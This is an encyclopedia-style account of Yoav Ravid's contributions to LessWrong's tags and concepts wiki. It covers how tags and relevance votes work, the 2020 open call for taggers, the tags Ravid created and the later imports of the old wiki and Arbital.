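# Yoav Ravid's work on the LessWrong tags and concepts wiki

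## How LessWrong's tags work and how they were opened to users in 2020

Yoav Ravid is a LessWrong user who created topic tags for the site in the summer of 2020 and later edited their wiki pages. LessWrong is a community blog and forum about rationality, which its members take to cover both forming accurate beliefs and acting effectively on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in March 2009, according to a short history on the EA Forum, a related site about effective altruism. Ravid has posted on LessWrong since at least 2019 but is not on the team that runs it. Their profile lists economic and governance mechanisms as their main interest.

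A tag on LessWrong is a topic label that users attach to posts. Each tag has its own page, with a description at the top followed by a list of every post with that tag. Anyone with an account can edit the description, so the pages also serve as a small encyclopedia of the site's ideas. LessWrong now calls them wiki-tags, and a Concepts page lists them by subject.

### From a new tag to an ordered list

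A user creates a tag by typing a name and, ideally, a description. The team's rule of thumb was that a topic deserved a tag once it had three good posts by at least two authors, as a team member explained in the comments on Ruby's *[Site Meta] Feature Update* (2020). (Ruby is the username of Ruben Bloom, who wrote most of the team's announcements about tagging.) There was also a loose upper limit on how many posts a tag should cover. For example, a tag for "reductionistic models" wouldn't help readers find posts, because it would cover the hundreds of LessWrong posts that explain things by reducing them to their parts.

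Many people apply a tag without reading its description, so a tag with a vague name slowly fills with posts that its creator never had in mind. The team therefore preferred the word a reader would search for (Emotions over Affect) and followed Wikipedia in adding a qualifier in parentheses, as in Relationships (Interpersonal). These qualifiers could also confuse taggers. In the comments on Ruby's *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* (2020), one tagger was unsure whether a post about estimating how long tasks take belonged under Calibration (Probability). Another defended the qualifier because "Calibration" alone means little to a newcomer.

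The team wanted a tag's description to open with a sentence that contained the tag's name and defined the topic. It would then link to related tags and, where they existed, to the best introductory posts and material on other sites.

Users apply a tag to a post by voting that it is relevant. Other users can then vote the tag's relevance up or down. Each vote has the same weight as that user's votes on posts and comments, which depends on their karma (the score a user earns from other people's votes). The post carries the tag as long as the votes add up to more than zero, so users remove a tag by voting it down. If earlier votes have brought a tag's total on a post to minus five, a user who tries to apply it with a vote worth two will see nothing happen. A tagger in the open-call thread complained that this looked like a bug.

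The relevance total also sets the order of the list. Raemon's *Tagging (Click gear icon to filter coronavirus content)* (2020), the team's first announcement of the feature, told voters to ask how high on the page a post should appear, and not how good it was overall. The top of the *Covid-19* tag page by jimrandomh and Raemon, as it stood about four years later, has the two scores pulling apart:

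| Place in the list | Post | Relevance | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LessWrong Coronavirus Link Database | 34 | 72 |
| 2 | Coronavirus: Justified Practical Advice Thread | 31 | 218 |
| 3 | LessWrong Coronavirus Agenda | 30 | 136 |

Sorting by karma would put the advice thread first and the link database last, but the margins are thin. According to a comment in the open-call thread, an ordinary upvote from most longtime users was worth two points, so two such votes would take the advice thread from 31 to 35 and to the top of the page.

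This is why the system needed many users. As Multicore, a very active tagger, pointed out in the open-call thread, one person can create a tag, describe it well and find the posts, but a decent ordering takes several people's votes. The team had considered a multiple-choice scheme in which voters would rate a post "Top" or "High", so that a single careful user could order a whole list. One commenter in the thread reasonably objected that if the median vote decided the order, a vandal could attach a tag to a batch of unrelated posts, rate them all "Top" and wreck a mature page, whereas a sum of many votes is hard to shift. The commenter had no strong preference in the end, and LessWrong kept the point totals.

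### Core tags and grades

LessWrong has six very broad tags that the team calls core tags: Rationality, AI, World Modeling, World Optimization, Practical and Community. The team wanted every post to have at least one, mainly so that readers could filter by them. Readers can add or subtract karma for a core tag on their own front page, which moves its posts up or down, or hide the topic altogether.

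The Rationality tag is for thinking better, while Practical is for doing better by other means, such as sleeping enough. World Optimization is about improving the world. World Modeling covers science, history and whatever else people study out of curiosity, and the team admitted that it could in a sense contain all the others. In April 2020 World Optimization also included self-improvement, though Ruby conceded that the name did not convey this. By late July the separate Practical tag covered self-improvement.

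Thousands of posts needed narrower labels, so the team introduced grades in July 2020 to steer volunteers towards the tags that most needed work.

| Grade | What a tag needed |
|---|---|
| A-Class | A valuable topic, a clear name and a lively explanation; many top posts, well ordered by relevance votes; links to neighbouring tags, advice on what to read, and outside resources |
| B-Class | A clear name, a great explanation and great posts, but less context or guidance |
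| C-Class | A basic, adequate description and roughly five to ten decent posts |
| Stub | Nothing; every new tag started here |
| Flagged | A serious problem, such as duplicating another tag or covering an unsuitable subject |

The team gave Postmortems & Retrospectives as an example of B-Class, Conservation of Expected Evidence as C-Class and Alief as a stub. It flagged a tag for the 2020 election because LessWrong tries to keep heated party politics to a minimum. A tag could also go back to being a stub if it had too many posts with no clear idea connecting them.

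Only moderators could change a grade. Users who had improved a tag could ask for a review in Ruby's *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread* (2020), where they also proposed new names and questioned odd uses of a tag. When one editor suggested that the Epistemic Modesty tag had reached C or B, the moderators gave it a C because the page conveyed the central idea but did not go into the arguments for and against it.

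The grades lasted about two months. On 23 September, Ruby's *New Tagging Power Tools* (2020) replaced them with flags. Any user could set a flag on a tag to mark a specific job and clear it once the job was done. The first flags were for moving LessWrong's old wiki, which began in 2009, into the tag system.

### Why the team wanted tags

On LessWrong, as on most forums, readers mainly see what people posted that week. In the open call, Ruby argued for tagging because this is a poor way to make intellectual progress. Thinkers build on earlier thinkers, Ruby said, and to do so they need a way to find each other's work and keep up a "sustained conversation" over years. Ruby's example was the Royal Society, whose members included more than half of the scientists who made major discoveries in the 150 years after its founding. This is weak evidence, as Ruby partly acknowledged, because a learned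 society tends to admit people who are already doing good science.

By July 2020, LessWrong had 81 posts about anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence as an observer. They had been written over the previous eleven years, but none in the last four months. Newcomers to the topic had no easy way to find them, and anyone thinking of writing another had little reason to expect that people would still be reading it a year later.

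Two days after the open call, longtime LessWrong author Abram Demski wrote in *PSA: Tagging is Awesome* (2020) that people find the site hard to read because it is full of jargon, and that a tag page can explain a term and collect the relevant posts in one place. Demski added that writing a tag's description is a good way to promote an idea one cares about.

One reader asked in the open-call thread whether tagging really needed dedicated volunteers, supposing that people could add tags whenever they noticed a gap. Someone replied that casual tagging produces several tags for the same concept, and that nobody goes back to put a new tag on old posts. They had looked into other wikis and concluded that nearly all the working ones depend on a small group of highly dedicated editors.

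What those editors should be like was less settled. A team member replying to Demski's post hoped above all for "dedicated ontologists", people who would think about how all of LessWrong's concepts fit together. A tagger answered that the main benefit came from enthusiasts labelling obscure topics that only they knew well. The team member wanted both, but worried that enthusiasts working separately would give the same topic different names. (Somebody also suggested leaving the job to GPT. The team tried GPT-3, which produced "Robotic Autonomy" among its ideas for new tags, and carried on recruiting people.)

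### From one tag to an open call

The team had been asking users about tagging since November 2019, but the pandemic made it release the feature early. By mid-March 2020, posts about Covid-19 made up half of the site's new content. On 21 March, Raemon, a member of the team, announced an unfinished version with a single tag, for the coronavirus, so that readers could follow the subject or hide it. Only administrators could apply the tag, but every user could vote on its relevance.

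A trial with many tags followed on 22 April. Anyone could now apply an existing tag, but creating one still required a moderator, so Ruby invited requests. Users asked for tags on investing, mechanism design and the philosophy of language, among other topics, and the team made several of them immediately. Ruby warned volunteers that their work might be lost if the team later decided to delete a tag.

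On 9 July, according to the list of announcements on LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* page, habryka, another team member, opened tag creation to every registered user. Users would create whatever tags they felt the site lacked. The team, which kept the final say over which tags existed, would merge duplicates, remove bad tags and take care of the descriptions.

On 28 July Ruby published the open call asking the whole community to help tag eleven years of posts. A progress bar on the front page showed what share of the more than 4,700 posts with at least 25 karma had a tag, and volunteers finished tagging them before the end of August.

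### What the site records about each contributor

The LessWrong team keeps votes on posts and comments private so that people will vote honestly. In July 2020 it decided to treat tagging as a kind of authorship, so that other users could see who had done it and give credit or catch vandals. After the open call went up, a comment in its thread announced a public Tagging Activity page showing who had applied tags and who had voted on relevance.

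Each tag also has a revision history. The entry for 24 November 2020 in the history of LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* tag lists the editor (Ruby), a version number, and the change in size, with 13 characters added and 7 removed. Ruby inserted "Wiki/" before "Tagging" and replaced "tagging" with "wiki-tag". Between such entries, the history lists each time someone applied the tag to a post. One of these lines lists Yoav Ravid as applying it to "Filter out tags from the front page?", another user's question from June 2022. This is evidence that Ravid tagged the post, but not that they wrote any of the tag's description.

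Since June 2021, tag pages have also listed their contributors, and hovering over a name highlights the text that person wrote. User profiles, such as that of the user Gavin, have a "Wikitag Contributions" section.

Establishing who created a tag is harder. The site's dashboard for wiki editors announced new tags with their creators' names, but it could misrepresent what a tag contained when it was created. Multicore created a tag for the Pomodoro Technique, a method of working in timed intervals, without a description and added a long one in the next edit. The dashboard then displayed that text beside the creation notice, as though the tag had been created with it. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, shows the name of a tag's last editor near the top of the tag's page, but that person may not have created the tag.

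A smaller problem is that some editors' names differ between sites. LessWrong's Ruby and jimrandomh appear as Ruben Bloom and Jim Babcock in the copy of the *Wiki/Tagging* history on its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Ravid has the same name in both. Comments in discussion threads are harder to attribute, because some copies omit the commenters' names, and then the only clue to who wrote a comment may be a reply that addresses them. Taggers also talked in a Slack channel and on at least one Zoom call, and could message the team privately, so a proposal made there would have left no public trace beyond any resulting edit.

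## The tags Ravid created and the changes Ravid proposed in summer 2020

Ravid made at least seven tags in the summer of 2020 and suggested changes to several others, working alongside the volunteers who were going through LessWrong's archive after the open call.

### Filling the progress bar

The progress bar on LessWrong's front page covered 4,735 posts, and volunteers filled it by 22 August, a little over three weeks after the open call. By late August, users had applied 15,440 tags to 8,022 posts, including more than 3,000 that the bar did not cover.

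The bar's threshold of 25 karma was an awkward compromise. In LessWrong's early years an upvote was worth one point, but by 2020 the average was about three or four, so an excellent old post could have less karma than a mediocre new one. In the comments on the *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*, a team member considered raising the threshold to 40 and upvoting deserving old posts until they cleared it, which would have let volunteers skip some dull posts and start improving descriptions. The team member dropped the plan, partly because it felt "kinda lame" to move the target while people were working towards it, and partly because it was fairly easy to give every remaining post at least a core tag.

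A full bar therefore didn't mean that every post was usefully tagged. A post tagged only "Rationality" counted as finished, although that tag hardly helps anyone find it. One tagger worried that once a post had any tag, nobody would come back to add the others.

Volunteers at first had to open each post to tag it. A commenter asked for a way to do it from the drop-down menu beside a post's title, which already had such a button that only administrators could see. The team made tagging from the menu available to everyone, and somebody soon warned volunteers to use it only on posts they had read or whose subject was obvious, because titles can be misleading.

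Volunteers arranged a Zoom call to get through the last batch together. When the team asked how to thank them, one person suggested publishing a book of the year's best examples of tagging. The team named the top taggers in two lists, one for applying tags and one for creating tags and writing descriptions, and promised each of them a printed five-book set of posts from LessWrong's review of 2018.

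### Seven new tags

In a comment that began "Making tags is fun!", Ravid told the other volunteers in the open-call thread about seven tags they had made:

- Tagging
- Open Problems
- Summaries
- Prepping
- Meetups (topic)
- Category Theory
- Urban Planning / Design

A reply to the comment thanks "Yoav" for making the Category Theory tag, and that tag's revision history begins with an edit by Ravid, so the comment is Ravid's.

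Most of these tags cover subjects. Tagging, now Wiki/Tagging on LessWrong, is for posts about the tagging feature. Summaries instead groups posts by their form, whatever they are about. Someone else in the thread thought it might be good to separate tags for content, such as AI Risk, from tags for formats, such as dialogues or fiction. Open Problems doesn't fit neatly into either group, because LessWrong's page, as of plex's last edit in 2021, defined the topic as whatever a field has not yet figured out, which could be a question in any subject.

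The slash in Urban Planning / Design follows a convention Ruby had introduced for putting two neighbouring concepts, or two likely names for one concept, under a single tag. In the *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, Ruby's teammate Ben Pace found the slash in "Bayes Theorem / Bayesianism" fairly ugly and preferred to call the tag Bayesianism. Ruby thought the slash looked fine and that the site needed it.

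### The Category Theory description

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies objects, such as sets or groups, through the maps between them. Ravid knew very little about it, but noticed that LessWrong had a cluster of posts on the subject and no tag for them. Ravid created one and mentioned in the announcement that it needed work.

The first description, preserved in the revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Category Theory* page, was 773 characters long. In it, Ravid called the usefulness of category theory controversial and suggested that the field was perhaps an attempt to create "a language of generalizations". Ravid then added a joke, copied with a link from another piece of writing, that the whole subject might be the output of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on "algebraic optometry" and a website of joke proofs. Ravid ended with a note admitting their ignorance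 and asking someone to fix the text and delete the note.

Adam Shimi (adamShimi) was glad to see new tags but called this description uninformative and dismissive of a field with almost seventy years of work. Shimi thought the controversy was worth explaining, since people should question whether category theory is useful for rationality or AI, but wanted it in a note at the end. Shimi had not changed the text because other people might not share the objection, and because a tag description was perhaps only meant to record how LessWrong uses a term, in which case Ravid's might be adequate.

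Ravid agreed with the criticism, saying they had struggled with the description and maybe should have left it blank. They told Shimi he was welcome to edit it and would surely do better. Somebody else found the description hilarious and also urged Shimi to change it. Shimi soon posted a new version, which Ravid thought was much better.

Shimi's edit removed 704 of Ravid's 773 characters and added 495. The new text described category theory as the study of mathematical structures and how transformations conserve them, and traced it to algebraic topology, from which it spread to most of mathematics. Ravid's point about controversy stayed, but at the end, where Shimi had wanted it, and with a possible explanation: category theory usually arrives after the results, to organise them and connect them with results in other fields. (Even this didn't last. A later editor, MIN0010, replaced the doubts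 with a statement that current research is useful for AI and game theory, and by 2025 LessWrong's *Category theory* had a different text by other people.)

### Is a bad description better than none?

Ravid asked whether, next time, to leave the description empty or to write one that would probably be wrong and say so. One person answered "better a description than no description" and told Ravid they had made the right call. Another agreed that Ravid should keep writing descriptions even when they were likely to contain mistakes. Someone writing on the team's behalf encouraged people to create tags on topics they didn't know well, and others to improve the results without asking first. Anyone who disliked a change could object afterwards. In the same reply, they answered Shimi's question about usage by saying that descriptions should give a term's standard meaning and, if LessWrong uses the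 term differently, correct that usage or at least mention the difference.

The Category Theory tag is a good example of this policy working. If Ravid had waited until they understood the subject, the posts would have stayed scattered, and Shimi might never have thought to write about it. A poor text also gives an expert something specific to disagree with, which is often easier than starting from a blank page.

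But this is only one case, and a favourable one. Ravid had warned people about the description both on the page and in the thread, and a reader who knew the mathematics happened to be there. Even so, Shimi hesitated to overwrite another person's work, a concern that a blank page would not have raised. On a quieter tag, the hesitation could have lasted for years, and a newcomer would meanwhile have got the impression that category theory was mostly a joke.

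Some bad descriptions are also harder to spot than Ravid's was. The Intuition tag's description presumably read well, but a commenter noticed that someone seemed to have copied it from Wikipedia, whose licence requires anyone who reuses its text to share it on the same terms. The team had to add a licensing notice.

The note at the end of Ravid's text was important because, when a description is wrong, a warning helps readers know not to rely on it and editors know they can replace it. Without a warning, an empty page may well be safer than a wrong description, since anyone can see that the page is unfinished.

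### Related sequences

Ravid also found a way around a limitation of the tag pages. Many of LessWrong's best-known posts belong to sequences, which are series meant to be read in order, but a tag page breaks them up by listing individual posts by relevance. In the *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, a tagger asked whether the team planned to let people tag whole sequences, so that *Slack and the Sabbath*, for instance, could appear as a single link at the top of the Slack tag. The tagger saw complications, such as whether the individual posts should still appear in the list and whether every sequence should be eligible.

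Ravid replied that they had suggested the same thing elsewhere. In the meantime, they were adding a "Related Sequences" line to tag descriptions, with links to the relevant series, and pointed to the Epistemology tag as an example. They hoped real tagging would eventually replace these lines.

Ruby had thought about the problem early on and agreed that it was bad for twenty posts from one sequence to fill a tag. But the right behaviour looked tricky to work out, and the team had easier improvements to make first. Ruby wrote in the thread that Ravid's lines were the best solution for now, "even if some people miss the section". The tagger who raised the question had wanted sequences in the list itself because of this weakness, expecting that many users would never read the description.

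Someone in the open-call thread proposed much the same fix for the Newsletters tag: its description would link to the sequence that collected each newsletter, so readers could go straight to the one they wanted. A reader who likes one newsletter probably wants more of it, or more on its subject, not a list of unrelated ones.

Serial fiction was the extreme case. Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* takes up more than a hundred posts on LessWrong, and only the first had the Fiction tag. The user Gyrodiot offered to tag the rest. Ruby said no, so Gyrodiot removed the tag from the later chapters of two other stories for consistency. Multicore pointed out that those chapters then appeared at the top of the list of untagged posts. After hearing Raemon's arguments, Ruby reversed the decision and apologised, and Gyrodiot tagged every chapter of all three works. Gyrodiot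 then asked people to vote up the opening chapters so that readers would at least see the start of each story first.

### Names for a tag about confusion

Ravid also made a proposal about the name of a tag. A tagger was about to create a tag for a way of handling confusing questions, such as whether humans have free will or whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The method is to work out what in a person's thinking makes the question seem puzzling, until there is nothing left to explain. Yudkowsky had called this "dissolving the question", but the tagger misremembered it as dissolving the algorithm and also associated it with another of Yudkowsky's posts, about how an algorithm feels from the inside. The three candidate names were Dissolving the Question, Dissolving the Cognitive Algorithm, and How an Algorithm Feels From Inside.

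Ravid preferred the first name, "Dissolving the Question". They thought "Dissolving the Cognitive Algorithm" was an interesting name for the technique, but that nobody would recognise it. They also thought "How an Algorithm Feels From Inside" didn't sound like a tag, and that people wouldn't think of putting it on a post that tries to dissolve a question. This was a sensible test, because a tag's name has to work for the person applying it as well as for the person searching. Ravid still found "Dissolving the Question" awkward and suggested "Dissolving Questions".

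Multicore supported the plural. Ruby chose "Dissolving the Question" from the original three, but suspected that LessWrong needed a broader tag about becoming less confused, with this technique as one example.

### One broad tag or two narrow ones

The longest argument Ravid joined was about tribal behaviour, for which LessWrong had two tags. Blues and Greens took its name from the rival chariot-racing factions of the Byzantine Empire, which LessWrong writers use as an analogy for political tribes. Coalitional Instincts covered the psychology of taking sides. Somebody proposed merging them, perhaps under the name Tribalism, because "Blues and Greens" was little-used jargon and "Coalitional Instincts" was too formal.

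Kaj Sotala, who had chosen the name Coalitional Instincts, leaned towards keeping it. To Sotala, "tribalism" suggested attacking the other side, but the tag also covered behavior such as holding an outrageous belief out of pride in one's own group. Sotala thought people who assumed they knew what Tribalism meant might vote such posts off the tag, while an unfamiliar name would at least make them look at the description.

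Ruby doubted this, arguing that anyone who bothers to vote posts off a tag has probably read its description. Ruby thought the bigger danger was that readers would skip a name they didn't recognise, and had a gut feeling that this would cut the number of people who looked at the tag by a factor of two to five. Sotala came round to renaming the tag.

jimrandomh wanted to keep the remaining tag, Blues and Greens, for posts that use that analogy, which had become part of LessWrong's vocabulary. Ravid then suggested having both a Tribalism tag for the general subject and the existing Blues and Greens tag, with "(analogy)" or "(metaphor)" added to its name. Ruby thought the name could stay as it was if the two tags' descriptions explained the difference. Nobody in the thread made a final decision, though Ruby said habryka wanted to do a big clean-up of overlapping tags in a couple of weeks.

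In the same thread, Ruby gave more general advice that supports Ravid's version. A tagger had created a tag called Truth, Semantics, and Meaning and then found one called Map/Territory, LessWrong's phrase for the difference between beliefs and the reality they describe. The tagger thought the truth tag suited formal topics like the liar paradox, while the other was more about psychology, but the overlap was huge, so the tagger asked whether the distinction was worth keeping.

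Ruby's default was to have fewer, broader tags, because narrow ones take work to maintain. People had already put the Biology tag on posts that involved a living thing but wouldn't interest a biologist. With two similar tags, posts would end up in one, the other or both more or less at random. Anyone who wanted to keep both would need to choose the names together so that each suggested its own limits, for example "Truth (formal)" and "Map & Territory (Applied)". They would also need to mention the other tag early in each description, and somebody would have to check what people added. Good relevance votes would help, since misplaced posts do less harm at the bottom of a list.

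By that standard, Ravid was right to want the qualifier in the name. A reader who knows nothing about chariot racing can't guess what Blues and Greens is for, and many taggers will never open the description that explains it. Adding one word to make it "Blues and Greens (metaphor)" at least lets them know that the tag isn't about colours.

The number of posts under an existing tag also matters when deciding whether to create a narrower one. When someone made a separate tag for the Hard Problem of Consciousness (why there is subjective experience at all), the general Consciousness tag already had 46 posts, which was a lot to sift through for a reader interested only in the hard problem. The person who added Empiricism gave a similar reason, since Philosophy of Science had 63 posts. But Government had only two posts when a tagger in the open-call thread wondered whether to widen it or create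 Law and Legal Systems. The one reply said that law and government seemed like different things. They are, but with so few posts, a shared tag would have served readers just as well for the time being.

Starting with a broad tag is harder to undo than starting with narrow ones. Abram Demski had this problem with Logical Induction, a tag named after one method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted. People had used it for posts about that kind of uncertainty in general. Demski created a broader Logical Uncertainty tag and copied every post into it, but could not remove the unsuitable posts from the old tag because one person's downvotes weren't enough. Ruby offered to go through Demski's votes and add matching ones. Merging two tags would have been much simpler, because the team could delete one and redirect its address to the other.

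## Ravid's page edits after the old wiki was merged in, and what remains of them

LessWrong's old wiki ran on separate software at its own address. By 2020 it was much less active than the main site, though it still got about two thousand page views a day. On 12 September, about six weeks after the open call for taggers, Ruby announced in *The Wiki is Dead, Long Live the Wiki!* that LessWrong had copied 573 of the old pages, about 266,000 words, into the tag system. There they would appear in the site's search and have previews and comments, and people might keep them up to date.

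### Sorting and merging the old pages

Ruby went through about 600 old pages and decided what to do with each. According to Ruby's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, 76 became new tags, such as Planning Fallacy and Superintelligence. Another 111 covered topics that already had a tag, so someone would have to combine the two texts. The remaining 386 became "wiki-only" pages, which look like tag pages but can't be applied to posts.

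Some wiki-only topics were too minor for a tag, and others, like old chat logs, weren't really concepts. Many overlapped heavily with an existing tag. Ruby didn't want a post to have three to five nearly identical labels, and preferred one tag per cluster of ideas, linking to the related pages.

The one person judging so many pages made some mistakes. For example, a commenter noticed that the page on adversarial processes was missing. Ruby found that its row in the planning spreadsheet had been left blank and agreed to import the page.

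The 111 merges needed people. Software placed the old page's revision history in front of the tag's own history, but left the tag's text as it was until a volunteer combined the two versions. Until then, the history looked as though someone had deliberately thrown the old text away. One commenter concluded that the merger had hidden some of the more detailed material, such as a discussion of persuasive technology on the Dark Arts page, and suggested moving it to separate wiki-only pages. A reply explained that most of the missing text was simply waiting for someone to merge it. (This is worth remembering when using these histories to give people credit or blame, since a large deletion on a merged tag may have been nobody's decision.)

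The dashboard that LessWrong launched on 23 September made the work quicker. An editor could list every page with a particular flag, fix one, and press a "Next Tag" button to move to the next. Each imported page had a link to the original for comparison and a discussion section below the text where editors could leave questions. On launch day 75 merges remained, so volunteers had done about a third of them in eleven days. On 24 November Ruby announced that the import was complete, after dozens of hours of manual cleanup.

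Ruby thanked the people who had given their time, but it is unclear whether Ravid was one of them. The 111 didn't include any of Ravid's seven tags from the summer or either of the two history pages that Ravid edited the following February, so Ravid's known edits to those nine pages weren't part of the merging.

Ruby's list includes a tag named "Blues and Greens (metaphor)", which uses one of the two qualifiers Ravid had proposed in the summer. Ravid's comment is a likely reason for the change, but the list doesn't show who renamed the tag.

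### Two history pages, eight minutes apart

LessWrong has one tag for history in general and another for the history of rationality, which covers the LessWrong community and its forerunners. Ravid edited both on the morning of 9 February 2021.

The general page consists mostly of a quotation. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a history book is connected to an event by a chain of causes, just as eyesight is, so a rationalist has no excuse for ignoring things that happened before they were born. The revision history at LessWrong lists three changes to the text:

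| Editor | Characters added | What the change probably was |
|---|---|---|
| jimrandomh | 449 | The quotation, without its author's name |
| Ravid | 59 | A "Related Pages" line |
| Ravid | 47 | The credit to Yudkowsky and the essay *Making History Available* |

The first and last rows are nearly certain. The quotation with its opening label is exactly 449 characters long, the credit is exactly 47, and an earlier version of the text has the quotation without the credit. The middle row is slightly less certain because the "Related Pages" line is 60 characters long by a plain count, one more than the history records. Ravid's last edit, at 9:35 UTC according to LessWrong's *History*, therefore probably added the credit, and the links may have come earlier.

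This repair was useful because jimrandomh's version had a first-person paragraph in quotation marks, and readers had no way to tell whose words they were.

At 9:43, eight minutes later, Ravid made the last change to LessWrong's *History of Rationality*. The Alignment Forum's revision history for the page shows 45 characters added and none removed. The page's line "Related Pages: History of Less Wrong, History" is also 45 characters long.

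Ravid very likely wrote this line, though this is an inference. The evidence is the exact length, the similar line on the page Ravid had just been editing, and the older wording, which has no "Related Pages" line between its pointer to the Terminology / Jargon tag and its list of relevant organisations. Another editor had earlier expanded the page with a note saying they had "added related pages". That note could refer to the same line, but it would also fit the pointer or the list, both of which were already in that editor's text.

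Others wrote the rest of the description. Their edits widened the tag's scope from LessWrong and its associated sites to the whole community, and allowed any post "of strong historical interest".

With the new links, someone who arrives at the wrong tag can get to the other with one click. The two tags are easy to confuse, and taggers often used both. Of 26 posts listed under History of Rationality in late 2024, at least eight were also under History, including one on Bayes' theorem and one on a nineteenth-century prediction about industrial warfare.

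Ravid's links made the third page in the group, History of Less Wrong, reachable from both history tags. The links mattered more for this page than for the other two because it came from the old wiki as a wiki-only page. It can't appear among the labels on a post, so readers can reach it only by searching, browsing the Concepts page or following a link. Ruby's plan to have one tag per cluster depended on someone adding such links.

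The form of the line also fits advice given during the merger, when a volunteer asked whether related pages belonged in a comma-separated list near the top or in bullet points at the end. The advice was to put the closest topics in a short list near the top, to help readers discover them, and everything else in a separate list further down. There was no settled name for such a list, and "see also", "related tags" and "related tags and wikis" were all in use. Ravid's "Related Pages" had the advantage of covering wiki-only pages as well as tags.

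The line was still on LessWrong in November 2026, in the same words, more than five and a half years later.

### What became of the seven tags

Ravid had made a similar small improvement three weeks before the history edits. In July 2020 the description of the Summaries tag read "Summaries of papers, books, or anything else", as an early copy of LessWrong's *Summaries* has it. By 18 January 2021 Ravid had added "Sequences" to the list of things people summarise, along with links to the tags for book reviews and literature reviews. Both changes must be Ravid's, because LessWrong lists no other editor for the page. The addition made sense, as the first post under the tag is a summary of a sequence. (Ravid's own overview of selectorate theory, which explains politics by whose support a ruler needs, is there too.)

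All seven of the tags Ravid announced in the open-call thread have survived, although their descriptions have fared differently.

| Tag in summer 2020 | What happened to it | Last edit |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Planning / Design | Ravid's description unchanged | Ravid, July 2020 |
| Summaries | Description extended by Ravid | Ravid, January 2021 |
| Open Problems | Same name, later edited by plex | plex, August 2021 |
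| Meetups (topic) | Renamed Meetups & Local Communities (topic) and expanded | mingyuan, September 2021 |
| Prepping | Same name, one sentence with two listed editors | December 2024 |
| Tagging | Renamed Wiki/Tagging | Ruby, February 2025 |
| Category Theory | Description replaced | RobertM, February 2025 |

An unchanged description is not necessarily a good one. LessWrong's *Urban Planning / Design* page still had Ravid's single sentence in October 2025, saying that the tag covers ideas for designing cities and other urban environments better. The sentence is clear, but the page would probably have been a stub by the team's 2020 standards, and only 18 posts had the tag. The text may have lasted mainly because few people visited the page.

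The meetups tag is better evidence that Ravid had made a good choice, because others edited it and kept the main idea. Ravid's first description, from 31 July 2020, was 261 characters long. It limited the tag to posts about meetups in general and posts about specific meetups that offered some general insight. Multicore added 42 characters in August, the exact length of the current line about looking elsewhere for specific meetups. In September 2021, according to LessWrong, mingyuan added 239 characters and removed 65.

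mingyuan's version opens with the worldwide network of local groups and applies Ravid's rule to communities as well as meetups. At most 65 of Ravid's characters can have gone, so at least three-quarters of the original text survived, and in August 2026 LessWrong's *Meetups & Local Communities (topic)* still had the rule. It also still had the one post that Ravid had picked as an example, *What Are Meetups Actually Trying to Accomplish?*, which mingyuan had written in 2018. So the person who revised Ravid's description was an author Ravid had pointed readers to.

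The Tagging tag's name changed because the system's name did. Ruby announced that the import was complete and, the same day, settled on "wiki-tag" as the name for the combined pages. The runner-up, "twiki", had done worse in a poll and was harder to understand.

### Category Theory and the Arbital import

The largest change to one of Ravid's pages came with the import of Arbital, a website its founders hoped would succeed Wikipedia. It closed to new development in 2017, leaving a large body of writing on mathematics and AI alignment, including roughly 250,000 words by Yudkowsky. By early 2025 the site barely loaded. The LessWrong team worked with MIRI, the AI safety institute Yudkowsky co-founded, to move Arbital's public pages to LessWrong.

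The current Category Theory description almost certainly came from Arbital. Its text, by Mark Chimes and others, is dated 19 February 2025 on LessWrong, around the time of the import. It also begins with a list of topics the reader should know first, a feature that LessWrong kept for Arbital's pages but did not offer for new ones.

The new text is much more informative than anything the page had before. It defines a category, gives the three conditions that its maps must satisfy, and works through several examples. But several headings near the end have nothing under them, and a copy from June 2026 contains a request for better examples, similar to the one Ravid left in 2020. The text also omits whether category theory helps with rationality or AI, a question that Ravid had raised and Adam Shimi had kept. That omission may matter to LessWrong readers deciding whether to learn the subject.

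None of Ravid's description remains, but the tag still does what Ravid made it for. It had 29 posts in 2025, and people were still adding to it in 2026, including an April post on natural transformations.

The import also changed how readers find these pages, because the redesigned Concepts page lists those with the most "likes" first. A like counts as much as the user's strong vote, and everyone can see who gave it. One commenter pointed out that this buried Rationality Quotes, which had 136 posts but no likes. Someone replied that anyone who thought the page deserved attention could like it, and added that they and Ben Pace, who had gone through the pages together, had contributed much of the current score.

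That is a reasonable way to bring good articles to the top, but it doesn't suit most of Ravid's tags, because a one-sentence description gives readers little to like even when the list of posts below it is useful. The commenter suggested also considering the number of tagged posts, but the team member who replied preferred to leave the order to people's judgement.

### How much one editor matters

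During the open call, a commenter argued that nearly all working wikis depend on a few very dedicated editors. The merger partly supports this, since one person sorted about 600 pages and a group of volunteers did the rest by hand. Ravid's recorded work after that summer was much smaller. The dated changes from early 2021 are a few links, a credit and an extra word.

Still, the seven tags suggest that an occasional contributor can fill gaps. People had been adding pages to the old wiki for eleven years, and Ruby found none to merge with any of the seven. Someone else might have created the same tags a month later. Hundreds of new tags appeared that summer, so this seems quite likely for the meetups tag and less likely for the urban planning tag.

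Once a tag exists, people still have to apply it to posts. A log on the Alignment Forum's *Prepping* page shows how users shared this work for that tag. Of twenty entries up to about 2024, five are Ravid's, more than anyone else's, and the other fifteen belong to ten different users. Ravid applied the tag to four posts in 2020 and to one on first aid two or three years later. Four of these five were among the first fifteen posts on LessWrong's *Prepping* page in March 2026. The fifth is an essay about whether there will be any clear warning before human-level AI arrives, which has little to do with practical preparation. Ravid also applied the Open Problems tag to an essay about decision theory around 2023 or 2024, so they were still looking after some of their tags several years on.

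Readers of the pages can see little of this. On the Prepping page, Ravid and Ebenezer Dukakis are listed as editors of a single sentence, with no indication of who wrote which words, and a list of editors doesn't include who found the posts. After the Arbital import, one user asked for a list of the pages each person had worked on, because user profiles showed every edit separately, so many edits to one article filled the whole list. The team agreed this was an obvious thing to want but didn't have it yet. An earlier attempt to reward good editing by letting people vote on individual revisions hadn't worked out, and the new likes give editors no karma.

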